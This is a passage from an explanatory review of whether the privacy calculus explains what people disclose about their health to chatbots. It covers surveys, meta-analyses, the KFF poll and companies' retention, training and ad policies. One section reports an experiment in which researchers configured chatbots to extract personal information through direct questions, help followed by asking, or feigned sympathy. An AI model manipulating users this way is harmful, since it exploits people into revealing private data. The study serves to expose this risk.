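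The stigma surveys and this experiment may be compatible because they made different comparisons. The surveys compared people's willingness to tell a chatbot about stigmatised and ordinary conditions, while the experiment compared a chatbot with a doctor on a single topic. People may generally prefer to tell a doctor, but less strongly when they are ashamed of what they have to say. To test that, an experiment would have to vary both the listener and the stigma, and none of these studies did.

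### Trust

Alsaad and colleagues suggest that a lack of trust explains the low score for the chatbot, but they did not measure trust. Studies that did measure it have mostly found a weak link with intention. *Decoding user disclosure intentions in generative AI* (Niu and Mazhar, 2026) surveyed 1,034 Chinese users of tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek about disclosing personal information of any kind. Trust had a correlation of 0.54 with disclosure intention, but its coefficient was only 0.095 once the model included privacy concern and two other perceptions. Privacy concern had a coefficient of −0.541. *AI at everyone's fingertips?* (Link and Beckmann) asked 1,121 members of a German survey panel whether they planned to look for health information with AI, which need not involve disclosing anything. Trust had a coefficient of 0.065. In *Holistic or Analytic* (Lancelot Miltgen, Crossler and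 Mahid), 178 American online workers considered giving intimate details to a new health app, and trust had a coefficient of about 0.16.

The table shows the main standardised coefficients from the four surveys that estimated them.

| Study | What people said they would do | Benefit | Risk or concern | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs for health* | Disclose health information to a chatbot | 0.46 | −0.18 | No significant link (trust in healthcare and other institutions) |
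| Lancelot Miltgen and colleagues | Disclose five intimate details to a health app | 0.35 | −0.19 (risk) | 0.16 |
| Niu and Mazhar | Disclose personal information to generative AI | Not measured | −0.54 (privacy concern) | 0.10 |
| Link and Beckmann | Look for health information using AI | 0.42 (favourable attitude) | 0.00 (judged risk), −0.16 (worry) | 0.07 |

The small coefficients for trust understate its role because they leave out its effects through other factors. In the German study, trust also went with a more favourable attitude (0.262), which in turn went with intention (0.416), for a product of 0.109. Similar routes through social norms and people's confidence that they could use AI add about 0.05. With the direct coefficient of 0.065, the total is roughly 0.23. The corresponding totals are about −0.36 for worry and −0.11 for judged risk, so how worried people feel seems to matter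 more than how risky they judge AI to be. Niu and Mazhar's model has no path from trust to privacy concern, although the two had a correlation of −0.55, so it leaves out any effect that trust has by calming people's worries.

The other difficulty is that neither set of questions was specifically about trust in confidentiality. The Chinese participants answered questions about whether generative AI is believable, credible, trustworthy and accurate, and the German participants answered one about trust in AI in general. A woman can trust a chatbot's account of her liver enzymes without trusting the company to keep her drinking private, and only her trust in the company's confidentiality belongs in the probability of harm. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who let participants say why they had given the test chatbot their details. Trust that it would keep the information confidential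 was the second most common reason, chosen by 244 people.

### How the questions shape the answers

The main weakness of these studies is that participants only imagined being ill. The Dutch participants imagined having anaemia or an eating disorder, and most were imagining the chatbot too, since their average use of chatbots for health questions was 1.53 on a scale where 1 means never. The scenarios quoted in the paper also leave out much of what leads people to use a chatbot. In both, the patient has already seen a professional, so nobody is waiting nine days for an appointment with an unexplained result. Anderson and Agarwal found that people who felt worse about their health were more willing to disclose, so calm participants may well have understated what they would share if they were frightened. Oddly, the character in the Dutch scenarios has already sent the letter to the chatbot when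 participants are asked how likely they would be to share their medical data.

Kelly and colleagues did not ask whether participants had health conditions. More than four in five said they had another source they would ask instead of ChatGPT, usually a doctor, friend or relative. People without that alternative have more to gain from a chatbot, and a sample of students with access to universal healthcare probably includes few such people.

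Asking everything in one sitting can also distort the answers. Someone who has just said that she would not share her records may then rate the risks higher to sound consistent, or may tick the same part of every scale out of boredom. Alsaad and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between feeling uninhibited and being willing to disclose, so the two scales captured largely the same differences between people. The Dutch researchers also asked participants to list the benefits and risks of using chatbots for health before showing them the scenarios. People who have just written these down are more likely to consider them when answering, whether or not they would have done so at home with a lab report.

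The Dutch design could have addressed part of this problem. Each person answered questions about two scenarios, so the analysis could have tested whether the same person was more willing to disclose in the scenario where they saw more benefit. That comparison removes the effect of stable habits, such as always choosing high ratings. The published coefficient combines differences within the same person with differences between people, and the latter may account for much of it. Varying the benefit at random would be a stronger test, but none of these studies did so.

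The ten Dutch risk items also measure more than privacy, because they came from a general taxonomy of harms from language models. When Beets and colleagues discuss why risk mattered less than benefit, their examples are poor advice and damage to the environment, neither of which is a reason to hide one's medical history. Suppose a participant changes her mind only about privacy, and her answer to the item on leaks rises from 2 to 5. Her average across the ten items rises by 0.3 points, about half a standard deviation, and the equation predicts that her willingness will fall by only 0.09 points. Even if that one belief made her delete everything she had typed, her risk score would barely show the reason. The comparison between 0.46 and −0.18 therefore sets benefits against a mix of worries about AI, and perceived privacy risk could matter a good deal more if measured separately.

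The opposite error probably inflates the Chinese coefficient of −0.54. All five of Niu and Mazhar's items on privacy concern are about personal information, which is an improvement, but one asks whether people often think twice before providing it, which is close to asking whether they disclose it. The items on intention also mention benefits, such as sharing sensitive data "to receive personalized services". A person with no interest in personalised services would disagree whatever she thought about privacy, and without a separate benefit scale the analysis cannot distinguish her from someone who is worried.

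The form of the intention question also matters. Lancelot Miltgen and colleagues asked the same people about the same app in two ways. They used a single question about overall willingness to give all the information requested, and separate questions about each of five details (illnesses, mental health conditions, drug use, number of sexual partners in the past year and hours spent looking at pornography). Perceived risk was significantly related to intention only with the separate questions (−0.19, against −0.08 with the single question). Only the answers to the separate questions were significantly related to how many of the details people actually gave the app (0.27, against 0.15). The researchers conclude that single questions can make risk seem irrelevant and create the appearance of a privacy paradox.

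That warning is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. With 178 participants, a significant −0.19 and a non-significant −0.08 may not differ reliably. The item-by-item questions also covered exactly the details that the researchers later counted, which gives those questions an advantage. A bigger problem is that participants filled in their details before they answered questions about their intentions, so they may have been describing what they had just done.

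Still, asking about each item suits chatbots better than asking about overall willingness, because a user may be willing to share one fact and not another. The woman with the raised ALT might mention her statin but hesitate to mention the wine, and Kelly and colleagues' single question about uploading would produce one number for both. Even averaging three items into one score, as in the Dutch study, would not show which detail she was holding back.

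## Testing the prediction against what people actually share

The woman with the raised ALT might tell a survey researcher that she would never mention her drinking to a chatbot, then mention it to one that evening. To find out how often this happens, researchers need to observe what people share or ask them what they have already shared. This evidence is scarcer than evidence on intentions, and much of it comes from shopping sites and social networks. Only a few studies cover chatbots, and even fewer cover health.

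### The privacy paradox

Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne published one of the first direct tests of the privacy paradox in 2007. According to Williams and Nurse in *Optional Data Disclosure and the Online Privacy Paradox*, Norberg and her colleagues first asked people how willing they would be to disclose various pieces of personal information. Several weeks later, market researchers asked the same people for that information. Participants disclosed far more than they had said they would, whatever the type of information.

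Norberg's result concerns how much people share, whereas the privacy calculus is mainly a theory of who shares more than whom. Suppose four people say they would give a company two, three, four and five details about themselves, and later give five, six, seven and eight. Each shared three more details than they had said they would, but their stated intentions still predicted their order exactly. The result therefore doesn't refute the calculus, but it is a good reason not to treat the lukewarm answers in the Dutch survey by Beets and colleagues as a forecast of what people would type.

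Researchers also use the term "privacy paradox" for the claim that people's privacy concern has little or no effect on what they disclose, and that claim does threaten the model. Solove (2021), in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, recounts several of the studies behind it. The earliest, from 2000, used a chatbot, an animated shopping assistant that asked customers many irrelevant personal questions. Participants had signed an agreement allowing their data to be sold to an anonymous buyer. Most still disclosed enough in one session for a fairly revealing profile, and for many this contrasted sharply with the attitudes they had reported. In a later German experiment, people could buy a DVD from either of two identical shops. One was a euro cheaper but required their date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked for their year of birth and favourite colour. Nearly everybody chose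 the cheaper shop, although 95% said they were interested in protecting their personal information.

These results are a weak test of whether concern matters. If 95% of buyers are concerned and nearly all buyers take the discount, there are hardly any unconcerned buyers for comparison. Williams and Nurse had the same difficulty when they surveyed 112 people on the streets of four British cities in 2015. Of these, 92% agreed that privacy was important to them and 2% disagreed. The form also asked for marital status, employer and Twitter handle, with "Prefer Not To Say" as an option for each. More than 99% of participants gave information they could have withheld. The researchers came from the University of Oxford and handed out chocolate bars, so respondents may reasonably have thought the risk was low.

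Solove argues that there is no privacy paradox. People express a general attitude when they say they value privacy, but when they buy a DVD they are judging the risk of giving particular data to a particular shop, which reveals little about how much they value privacy overall. *Breaking the Privacy Paradox* makes the related argument that disclosing information is not the same as giving up one's privacy. A patient who uploads a blood test may still expect the company not to sell it, so she isn't contradicting herself when she says that privacy matters to her.

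Both arguments imply that people are not being inconsistent, but neither shows that they weigh risks and benefits. Solove's argument is also weaker when the attitude and the behaviour concern the same thing. If someone worries specifically about giving medical records to AI tools and then gives her records to one, there is little difference between the general attitude and the particular choice.

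### How well concern predicts disclosure

Individual studies of privacy concern and disclosure have reached conflicting results, so researchers have combined them in meta-analyses. *Online privacy concerns and privacy management* (Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar, 2017) covers 166 studies with 75,269 participants in 34 countries. People who were more concerned about privacy were less likely to use online services and to share information, and more likely to take protective measures. Concern did not predict whether people used social networks, which fits the privacy paradox.

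The pooled correlation between privacy concern and information sharing was −0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to −0.07. This is small but not negligible. If half the people in a group were worried and half the group shared some detail, a correlation of −0.13 would mean that 43.5% of the worried people shared it, compared with 56.5% of the others. Knowing that a particular person is worried would therefore help very little in guessing whether she will share.

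Yu and colleagues published a meta-analysis in 2020 and concluded that the paradox does exist. They fitted a path model in which concern had no significant direct effect on disclosure behaviour. Dienlin and Sun (2021), in *Does the privacy paradox exist?*, object that concern should work mainly through intention. A worried person decides not to share her records and then doesn't share them. The direct effect leaves out that route, so it can be close to zero even if worry is what stopped her. Dienlin and Sun add that a non-significant result may only mean that the data were too imprecise to detect a small effect. They also found an error in the statistics that Yu and colleagues had used to compare their models.

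The simple correlation in Yu and colleagues' data was −0.06, with an interval from −0.12 to just below zero. Dienlin and Sun propose treating correlations between −0.05 and 0.05 as too small to matter. By that standard, the interval from Baruh and colleagues lies wholly outside the negligible range, which is evidence against the paradox. The interval from Yu and colleagues falls partly inside that range, so it shows only that concern doesn't increase sharing. Dienlin and Sun disclose that most of Dienlin's earlier studies had found evidence against the paradox. They also point out that Yu and colleagues did not publish the results of the individual studies, so a reanalysis can't correct any mistakes made in collecting them.

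In Yu and colleagues' data, perceived privacy risk had a correlation of −0.165 with behaviour, more than twice as strong as that of privacy concern. Perceived risk is more useful for judging the privacy calculus because the model is about the risk a person sees in a particular disclosure, which general concern measures only roughly. A man may be very worried about data brokers and see almost no risk in asking a chatbot about his knee. Much of the research on the privacy paradox has therefore tested the calculus with a measure that was likely to make it look weak.

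Baruh and colleagues found that, for most outcomes, the relationship with privacy concern was about the same whether a study measured intentions or behaviour, but for information sharing it differed. Studies of what people say they would share are therefore an unreliable guide to how strongly concern affects what they do share, even if both kinds of study agree on the direction of the effect.

### Differences between people and changes within one person

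Most of these studies compare different people at a single moment, but the privacy calculus is about how one person decides. People who worry more about privacy may also be older, go online less and have less occasion to share anything. In that case they would share less even if worry had no effect. A better test is to follow the same people over time and see whether each person shares less when more worried than usual.

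Dienlin, Masur and Trepte (2021), in *A longitudinal analysis of the privacy paradox*, used a paper questionnaire to survey 1,403 people from a sample of the German population three times, at six-month intervals, between May 2014 and May 2015. Each time, participants rated their concern about online privacy and reported how often they disclosed ten kinds of information online, including medical information, on a scale from never to daily. The researchers then split each person's answers into a stable personal average and the deviations from it.

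People who were more concerned on average than others shared slightly less on average (a correlation of −0.09). People also shared slightly less than usual when they were more concerned than usual (−0.10). The second correlation is more valuable because fixed characteristics such as education or temperament cannot produce it, though a temporary event still could. For example, someone who has just had a bad experience with an online shop may worry more and shop less for a while, and would then share less whether or not the worry was the reason.

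The effect did not last. Concern at one point had no detectable relationship with sharing six months later (0.01), and sharing had no detectable relationship with later concern (−0.03). So there was no sign that people who shared more became either more anxious about it or more relaxed. Six months may be too long an interval. Someone who reads about a data breach might be careful for two weeks, and a questionnaire months later would miss it.

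Dienlin and colleagues also asked whether people thought it sensible to disclose each of the ten kinds of information. This was by far the better predictor of disclosure, with a correlation of 0.66 between people and 0.15 within them. The result seems to support the calculus strongly, because judging a disclosure sensible is close to concluding that its benefits outweigh its risks. However, people who give out their address every week are likely to call it sensible because they already do it. The much lower correlation within people also suggests that the association mostly reflects stable differences between people, rather than individuals changing their minds and then their behaviour.

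All of this relies on people's memory of routine behaviour from years before modern chatbots. Unlike web forms, chatbots can also ask follow-up questions, and that could affect what people share.

### What people disclose to chatbots

Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Actual Self-disclosure to Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots*, ran an online experiment with 222 participants and observed what they disclosed instead of asking what they would disclose. They varied how human-like the chatbot was. A more human-like design could make the chatbot feel less distant, but it could also cause the unease people feel towards things that are almost human. Privacy concern reduced disclosure, as the calculus predicts, but the effect was weaker when the information was highly sensitive. Trust in the chatbot did not reliably increase disclosure.

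Zhang and Zhu found that worry mattered less for sensitive information, whereas the decision rule in its simplest form implies that it should matter more. Suppose a worried person puts the chance of a leak at 3% and an unworried person puts it at 1%. If exposure would cost $100, their expected harms differ by $2, but if the information is more sensitive and exposure would cost $5,000, they differ by $100.

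Worry may reduce answers to the most sensitive questions by less because hardly anyone answers them, which leaves worried people little room to answer fewer than everybody else. Suppose unworried people answer eight of ten mild questions and two of ten sensitive ones, while worried people answer five and one. Worry then reduces mild answers by three and sensitive answers by only one, although it halves the number of sensitive answers. Another possibility, which is harder to reconcile with the privacy calculus, is that people disclose sensitive matters because they badly need to talk about them, and at that point stop considering the risk. The two explanations have very different implications for health, where the most sensitive facts are often the ones that matter most to the answer.

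Zhang and Zhu conclude that actual sharing works by different mechanisms from intentions to share. For trust, the difference is smaller than that suggests, because most of the surveys also found only weak direct links between trust and intention. The sample of 222 is also small. A study of that size would detect a true correlation of 0.10 between trust and disclosure only about one time in three.

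A chatbot's behavior may affect what people share more than their beliefs do. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to talk with one of several chatbots on any subject they liked. Some chatbots were ordinary, and the researchers had set up each of the others to seek personal information by asking outright, by giving help and then asking, or by asking during a warm and sympathetic conversation. Participants learned the study's full purpose only afterwards, when they could withdraw their data.

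People disclosed almost nothing personal to the ordinary chatbots, which seldom asked. They disclosed the most to chatbots that asked outright or helped first, and the sympathetic chatbots fell in between. More than 90% of those who talked to an information-seeking chatbot disclosed something, and more than 80% responded to every personal question. When the researchers instead offered a voluntary form before the chat and promised a more personalised experience in return, only 24% disclosed anything. People most often shared their age, hobbies and country. They shared health conditions less often, perhaps because they were more careful with them or because the chatbots asked about them less.

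Participants rated the chatbots that asked for information outright, and those that helped before asking, as riskier than the sympathetic and ordinary ones. They trusted the sympathetic chatbots about as much as the ordinary ones but told them considerably more. Zhan and colleagues connect their findings to the privacy paradox, because people often recognised the risk and disclosed anyway.

In the experiment, the groups that saw the most risk disclosed the most, but the chatbot's persistent questions could have caused both. Participants also rated the risk after the conversation, so a high rating may reflect the conversation itself and not what they thought while typing. The experiment shows that a chatbot's manner can change disclosure and perceived risk separately, but not whether, among people talking to the same chatbot, those who saw more risk disclosed less.

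The study bears on the benefit side of the privacy calculus. The researchers predicted that people would disclose most to chatbots that helped before asking for personal information, because those users would be getting something in exchange, but chatbots that simply asked received about as much. However, the chatbots that simply asked also helped users with their requests in 54% of conversations, without being instructed to. Users in the two groups may have received similar benefits, in which case the comparison is a weak test of whether benefits increase disclosure.

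Some participants protected themselves by lying or being vague. One told a chatbot to call him Josh and added that the name was fictitious for safety reasons. Of the 41 participants who admitted giving false details and whose details the researchers could check against the recruitment platform's records, 40 had done so. Of those 40, 33 had talked to the chatbots that people rated as riskiest. A person weighing risks might do this, since a false name makes exposure less harmful without making the advice worse. Lying about symptoms works less well. The woman with the raised ALT would get the same advice under a false name, but worse advice if she lied about the wine.

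False details also complicate the evidence from real chat logs, which record what people typed when no researcher had given them a task. Zhan and colleagues cite an analysis of ShareGPT52K, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, which found that users often revealed sensitive material such as medical records and payslips. An analysis of another collection, WildChat, found people sharing details about their health and relationships in many contexts. Along with the purchased chat histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, these logs show that people tell chatbots private things. They can't show whether the privacy calculus explains it, because they don't record what users expected to gain, what they feared or what they decided to leave out.

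*PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested whether language models could predict how individual people had answered questions about sharing data. It used 1,000 participants from five published studies of privacy and AI, and gave the models each person's stated privacy attitudes, previous experience with AI and, where available, demographics. The best model was right 40.4% of the time. Privacy attitudes alone were often not the most useful information, and instructing the models to reason by the privacy calculus made almost no difference. One participant agreed that it was usually bothersome when online companies asked for personal information, but also reported often sharing identifiers such as a name or email address with a chatbot.

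This is weaker evidence against the privacy calculus than it seems, because the answers come from questionnaires and the personal profiles didn't include the benefits that people expected. A model that weighs benefits against risks can't predict much without information about the benefits. The result does show that general attitudes are poor predictors of an individual's answers.

### Uploading medical records: the KFF poll

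The best evidence on concern and behaviour for health information specifically comes from KFF (2026), which polled 1,343 US adults between February 24 and March 2. KFF asked both how concerned people were about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools and whether they had given such information to one, so the two measures match unusually well. Among all adults, 77% were very or somewhat concerned, and 13% had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. Among those who had uploaded such information, 65% were concerned.

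The last figure makes a good headline about the privacy paradox, since about two in three uploaders did something that worries them. But it does not show whether concerned people upload less. For that one needs the share of concerned people who upload, which is a different quantity from the share of uploaders who are concerned. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(uploaded, given concerned) = P(concerned, given uploaded) × P(uploaded) ÷ P(concerned)

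= 0.65 × 0.13 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 0.11

For everyone else, the same calculation is 0.35 × 0.13 ÷ 0.23, or about 0.20. The arithmetic is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary adults who match KFF's percentages.

| Out of 1,000 US adults | Uploaded | Did not upload | Total | Upload rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 85 | 685 | 770 | 11% |
| Not concerned | 45 | 185 | 230 | 20% |
| All | 130 | 870 | 1,000 | 13% |

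Unconcerned people were nearly twice as likely as concerned people to have uploaded medical information. Most uploaders are still concerned, but that is because most Americans are, and it has no bearing on whether concern predicts disclosure. If concern and uploading are treated as yes-or-no variables, the correlation between them is about −0.11, close to the −0.13 that Baruh and colleagues found across very different kinds of information. A correlation this small can correspond to a sizeable difference in rates when the behaviour is fairly rare.

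Sampling error makes the size of the gap uncertain. KFF interviewed 458 people who had used AI for health in the past year, and 41% of them, fewer than 200 people, had uploaded something. KFF gives a margin of six points for all 458, so the margin for uploaders alone is probably around nine. If the true share of concerned uploaders were 74%, the upload rates would be nearly the same, at about 12.5% for concerned people and 15% for unconcerned people. If it were 56%, the rates would be about 9.5% and 25%. The direction is probably right, since 79% of non-uploaders were concerned, 14 points more than uploaders, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap that large.

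A more serious problem is that two-thirds of adults had not used AI for health. They are unlikely to have uploaded a test result, and some may avoid AI because they distrust it. If non-users are more worried than users, concern could keep people away from chatbots without affecting what users share. KFF reports that majorities of a similar size were concerned among AI health users, but the result depends heavily on the exact share. If 77% of users were concerned, as in the whole population, then about 35% of concerned users had uploaded something, against 62% of the rest. If 70% were concerned, the rates would be 38% and 48%, and if 65% were, the rates would be equal.

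The poll also leaves out expected benefit, the other half of the calculus. KFF's published figures don't allow a fair comparison between concerned and unconcerned people who expect the same benefit. For 28% of AI health users, a major reason for turning to AI was that they had received test results before they could discuss them with a provider. These people have a document to upload and a reason to want it explained, so they may upload it however worried they are. Among adults under 30, 19% had uploaded medical information, compared with 13% of all adults. Concern was about equally common at every age, so something else must explain the difference, and it could be expected benefit.

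Only a quarter of uploaders were very concerned, and about 40% were somewhat concerned. The privacy calculus predicts that somebody who is somewhat concerned but badly wants to know what a result means will upload it. However, KFF asked about concern after people had uploaded their records. Some may have been more worried beforehand and relaxed when nothing bad happened, and others may have started worrying only afterward.

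### Which predictions hold for behaviour

The prediction that worried people share less holds up best. Estimates of this link are all negative and small, across different countries, decades and kinds of information.

| Evidence | What it compares with sharing | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Baruh and colleagues | Privacy concern | −0.13 |
| Yu and colleagues, in Dienlin and Sun | Privacy concern | −0.06 |
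| Yu and colleagues, in Dienlin and Sun | Perceived privacy risk | −0.17 |
| Dienlin and colleagues | Being more concerned than other people | −0.09 |
| Dienlin and colleagues | Being more concerned than one usually is | −0.10 |
| KFF | Concern about medical information given to AI tools | −0.11 (calculated from the percentages above) |

These figures are so consistent that the strong version of the privacy paradox, in which concern makes no difference, is probably false. But they are too small for anyone to conclude that a person who shared her records was not worried, or that a worried person will keep hers to herself.

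The prediction about benefits had the strongest support in surveys of intention, but it has been tested least on behaviour. Zhan and colleagues found that people disclosed no more to chatbots that helped first, but their comparison was flawed. KFF's data on why people use AI come only from those who did use it. A frightened patient may plausibly upload an unexplained result because she expects an answer, but nobody seems to have varied the answer people expect and counted how many upload their results.

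For sensitive information, the behavioural evidence goes against the simplest version of the rule, although this may be because people disclose so little on the most sensitive questions. Trust has been a weak predictor of both intention and behaviour. If Norberg's participants are typical, people also share more than they say they would, so a company or regulator that estimated how much medical information people will give to chatbots from surveys of intention would probably guess too low.

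## Establishing what companies do with health conversations

If the woman with the raised ALT uploads her lab report to a chatbot as a PDF that includes her name and date of birth, whether she has judged the risk well depends on who can read the file, how long the company keeps it and what else the company does with it. Outsiders can rarely observe any of this, but they can read company documents that set out what each company allows itself to do. Lawsuits and news reports occasionally reveal what a company has done.

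### Reading the companies' documents

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, collected 28 documents from six US chatbot developers. Besides OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, these were Anthropic, which makes Claude, Amazon, whose chatbot is called Nova, and Meta, which offers Meta AI. The researchers followed the links from each company's main privacy policy as it stood in May 2025, then opened a new account with each chatbot and gathered the policies linked from the sign-up pages, chat window and settings. They labelled the provisions by hand, using a scheme based mainly on California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member checked the labels.

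The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train their models on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training. The researchers relied instead on a notice in the Nova interface telling users that the company may review and keep their conversations to improve its services, including AI models. OpenAI had spread its rules over six documents, four of them FAQ pages, so someone who read only the main policy would have missed some of the rules.

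Companies often write that they "may" use chats. King and colleagues count this as use unless the company rules it out. That is a sensible assumption for users, but it means the study measured what companies allow themselves to do. How often they do it remains unknown.

Some terms have since changed. In September 2025, Anthropic switched from training on Claude conversations only if the user agreed to training on them unless the user objects. Christakis compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2026 and found that all five train on consumer chats by default (*New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals). He did not include Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, whose terms may have changed since May 2025.

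### Storage and human review

According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, ordinary chats, archived or not, stay in a user's account until the user deletes them. OpenAI encrypts chats in storage and in transit. This protects a lab report shared in a chat from someone who steals a disk or intercepts the connection, but OpenAI's systems must still decrypt the report for the model to answer questions about it.

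People may read the report too. All five providers in the 2026 comparison reserve the right to let people see consumer conversations for safety, quality, rule enforcement or customer support. Christakis found that only Google prominently warns users in the chatbot itself not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Google also separates reviewed chats from the user's account, but a reviewer could still identify her if her name is printed on the report.

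King and colleagues cite a Business Insider investigation in which contract workers who reviewed Meta's chatbot conversations said they routinely saw identifying information. The reporters identified at least one user from the chats they obtained. The investigation covers only Meta, and nobody outside the other companies knows how typical it is. According to Christakis, users generally can't tell who may see their conversations, under what constraints or for how long. The woman with the lab report can therefore only guess at p, the probability of harm in the privacy calculus.

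### Training on the conversation

Unless she has changed her settings, the company may also use the conversation for model training. Google's setting, Keep Activity, also controls whether Gemini saves chats, so a user who turns it off generally can't return to past conversations about her results. At least two of the other providers let a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down override the user's opt-out for the entire conversation, without warning her. If she clicked the thumbs-up because the explanation of her liver enzymes was clear, she could also be allowing the company to train on the report she shared.

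The companies' use of attached files is harder to establish. King and colleagues write that Amazon, Google and OpenAI may train on uploaded files, but their summary table lists Amazon and OpenAI as unspecified on this point. They also write that Google may train on uploaded images, but the table lists it as not doing so. This contradiction matters for a patient who photographs her lab report. They consistently report that, in May 2025, Microsoft excluded the contents of uploaded files from training. Microsoft was also the only one of the six companies to state that it removes names, contact details and sensitive personal data from chats before training on them. A patient who typed her results into Copilot instead of uploading them would be relying on that removal alone.

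### Why deletion does not remove what a model has learned

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them in many small steps. In simplified form, each step is

new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient)

The gradient is calculated from a batch of training text and shows how to change each weight so that the model predicts that text better. The lab report would be a tiny part of one batch, but it would slightly shift the weights, and every later gradient depends on those shifted weights. The company therefore can't subtract her contribution later, even if it had recorded exactly what that contribution was. Deleting the PDF from a server doesn't change the weights. The dependable remedy is to retrain without the report, starting from an earlier version of the model, which is very expensive. US regulators have made three companies delete algorithms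 along with the personal data used to build them, but none was a large chatbot developer.

The model won't necessarily repeat her ALT level to a stranger. Models can memorise text, and Christakis mentions a Stanford and Yale study in which researchers got leading models to reproduce thousands of words of their training data. But models memorise text much more readily when they have seen it many times, and a single lab report probably appears only once. OpenAI also states that it trains its models not to retain personal information from chats. King and colleagues conclude that the risk from any one piece of training data is very hard to estimate but probably isn't zero. This patient seems more likely to be harmed by an employee reading the report or by a breach of the stored copy.

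### How long the companies keep it

| Chatbot | How long the company keeps a chat | Date of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | 2026 |
| Gemini | 18 months by default, or 3 or 36 if the user chooses; up to three years if a person has reviewed it | May 2025 |
| Claude | 30 days if the user has opted out of training, otherwise five years | September 2025 |
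| Meta AI | As long as Meta considers it necessary | May 2025 |
| Nova | No time limit | May 2025 |

A Claude user who allows training also allows the longer, five-year storage, although deleting a conversation ends that period early. King and colleagues found that every developer they studied appeared to keep at least some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks.

When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI removes it from her account immediately and erases it from its systems within 30 days. The 30-day limit doesn't apply to chats that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from her account, or that it must keep for security or legal reasons. Removing the name from a lab report may not be enough to de-identify it, because the remaining details can sometimes be traced to the patient.

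The legal exception had a large effect in 2025, when a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have erased, as part of a copyright case brought by The New York Times. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reported that OpenAI had been keeping deleted and temporary chats since mid-May. A patient who had deleted a conversation about her liver that spring could not have foreseen the order, which arose from a dispute unrelated to her health. Normally, OpenAI does not train on temporary chats or save them in the user's history, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

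### Advertising

In February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for logged-in US adults on its Free and Go plans. Christakis reports that OpenAI personalises the ads by default and, if memory is also on, uses past chats and saved memories to choose them. Zaman and Hoque found that saved memories often contain health information, so ad personalisation can draw on it, though this doesn't show that OpenAI uses health information to sell medicines.

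In Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), King gives an example of how such a use might begin. Someone asks for low-sugar or heart-friendly recipes, and the company's software classifies them as medically vulnerable. They then see ads for medication, and eventually the inference might reach an insurer. King calls the scenario realistic, but it illustrates what the terms leave possible, and she does not describe a case of it happening.

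All five providers in the 2026 comparison promise in some form not to sell user data. Under such a promise, a company can still share conversations with contractors that host data, review chats or provide customer support. These contractors usually work under legal limits, but users seldom learn who they are.

### How the promises about ChatGPT's health feature changed

OpenAI announced a health feature for ChatGPT in January 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate space with its own files and memories, available to a small group of early users. OpenAI said that health information would never flow from this space into other chats and that it would not train its models on conversations there.

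When OpenAI opened the feature to US adults in July, it dropped the separate space and let ChatGPT draw on connected records in any conversation. Among people who already had access, more than 70% of health conversations had taken place outside that space, without its extra protection. Users can connect Apple Health, One Medical, the lab testing company Function Health and the patient portals of many US hospitals. *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 19 November OpenAI extended the feature to Android phones and to Dots, its assistant that sends unprompted reminders and suggestions.

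In July OpenAI also promised not to use connected records, or conversations that drew on them, to train its foundation models or target ads, regardless of the user's settings. For a while, this protection did not cover an uploaded PDF unless the conversation also used connected data.

OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, narrowed that promise. OpenAI still does not train its foundation models or target ads on the synced data itself. But depending on the user's settings, it may now use conversations that refer to the data, and content derived from the data, to improve its models.

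| | January 2026 | July 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where ChatGPT uses health records | In a separate space | In any conversation | In any conversation |
| Training on synced records | No | No | No |
| Training on conversations that use them | No | No, whatever the settings | Yes, unless the user has turned off model improvement |
| Ads based on synced records | Not mentioned | No | No |
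| Ads based on conversations that use them | Not mentioned | No | The notice makes no specific promise |
| Health conversations can create memories for use in other chats | No | Yes, if memory is on | Yes, if memory is on |

If ChatGPT looks up the woman's results and replies that her ALT has doubled since March, that reply is part of the conversation, not the synced file. OpenAI can therefore train on the reply, which contains the most important fact in the file, and still keep its promise not to train on the file. She can prevent this by turning off model improvement in her settings. OpenAI does not state in the notice whether the new rule applies to conversations that people had under the July promise, or whether it removes names and test results before training.

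The permission setting has changed too. In July, ChatGPT asked by default before using connected health information. According to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* (2026), people who connect their records now get their general setting for plugins, the add-ons that link ChatGPT to other services. That setting defaults to "Allow low-risk actions", which is more permissive than the option to allow read actions, so ChatGPT can presumably look up a lab result without asking. Users can still choose to have it always ask.

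If she disconnects her records, OpenAI deletes the synced copy within 30 days, but any result ChatGPT has already quoted stays in the conversation until she deletes the conversation too. OpenAI may also disclose her data to meet legal obligations or in connection with a business transaction. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, cites the 2025 bankruptcy sale of the genetic testing company 23andMe as an example of what can happen to sensitive data held by a company outside HIPAA.

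### Why the same lab result can lose HIPAA's protection

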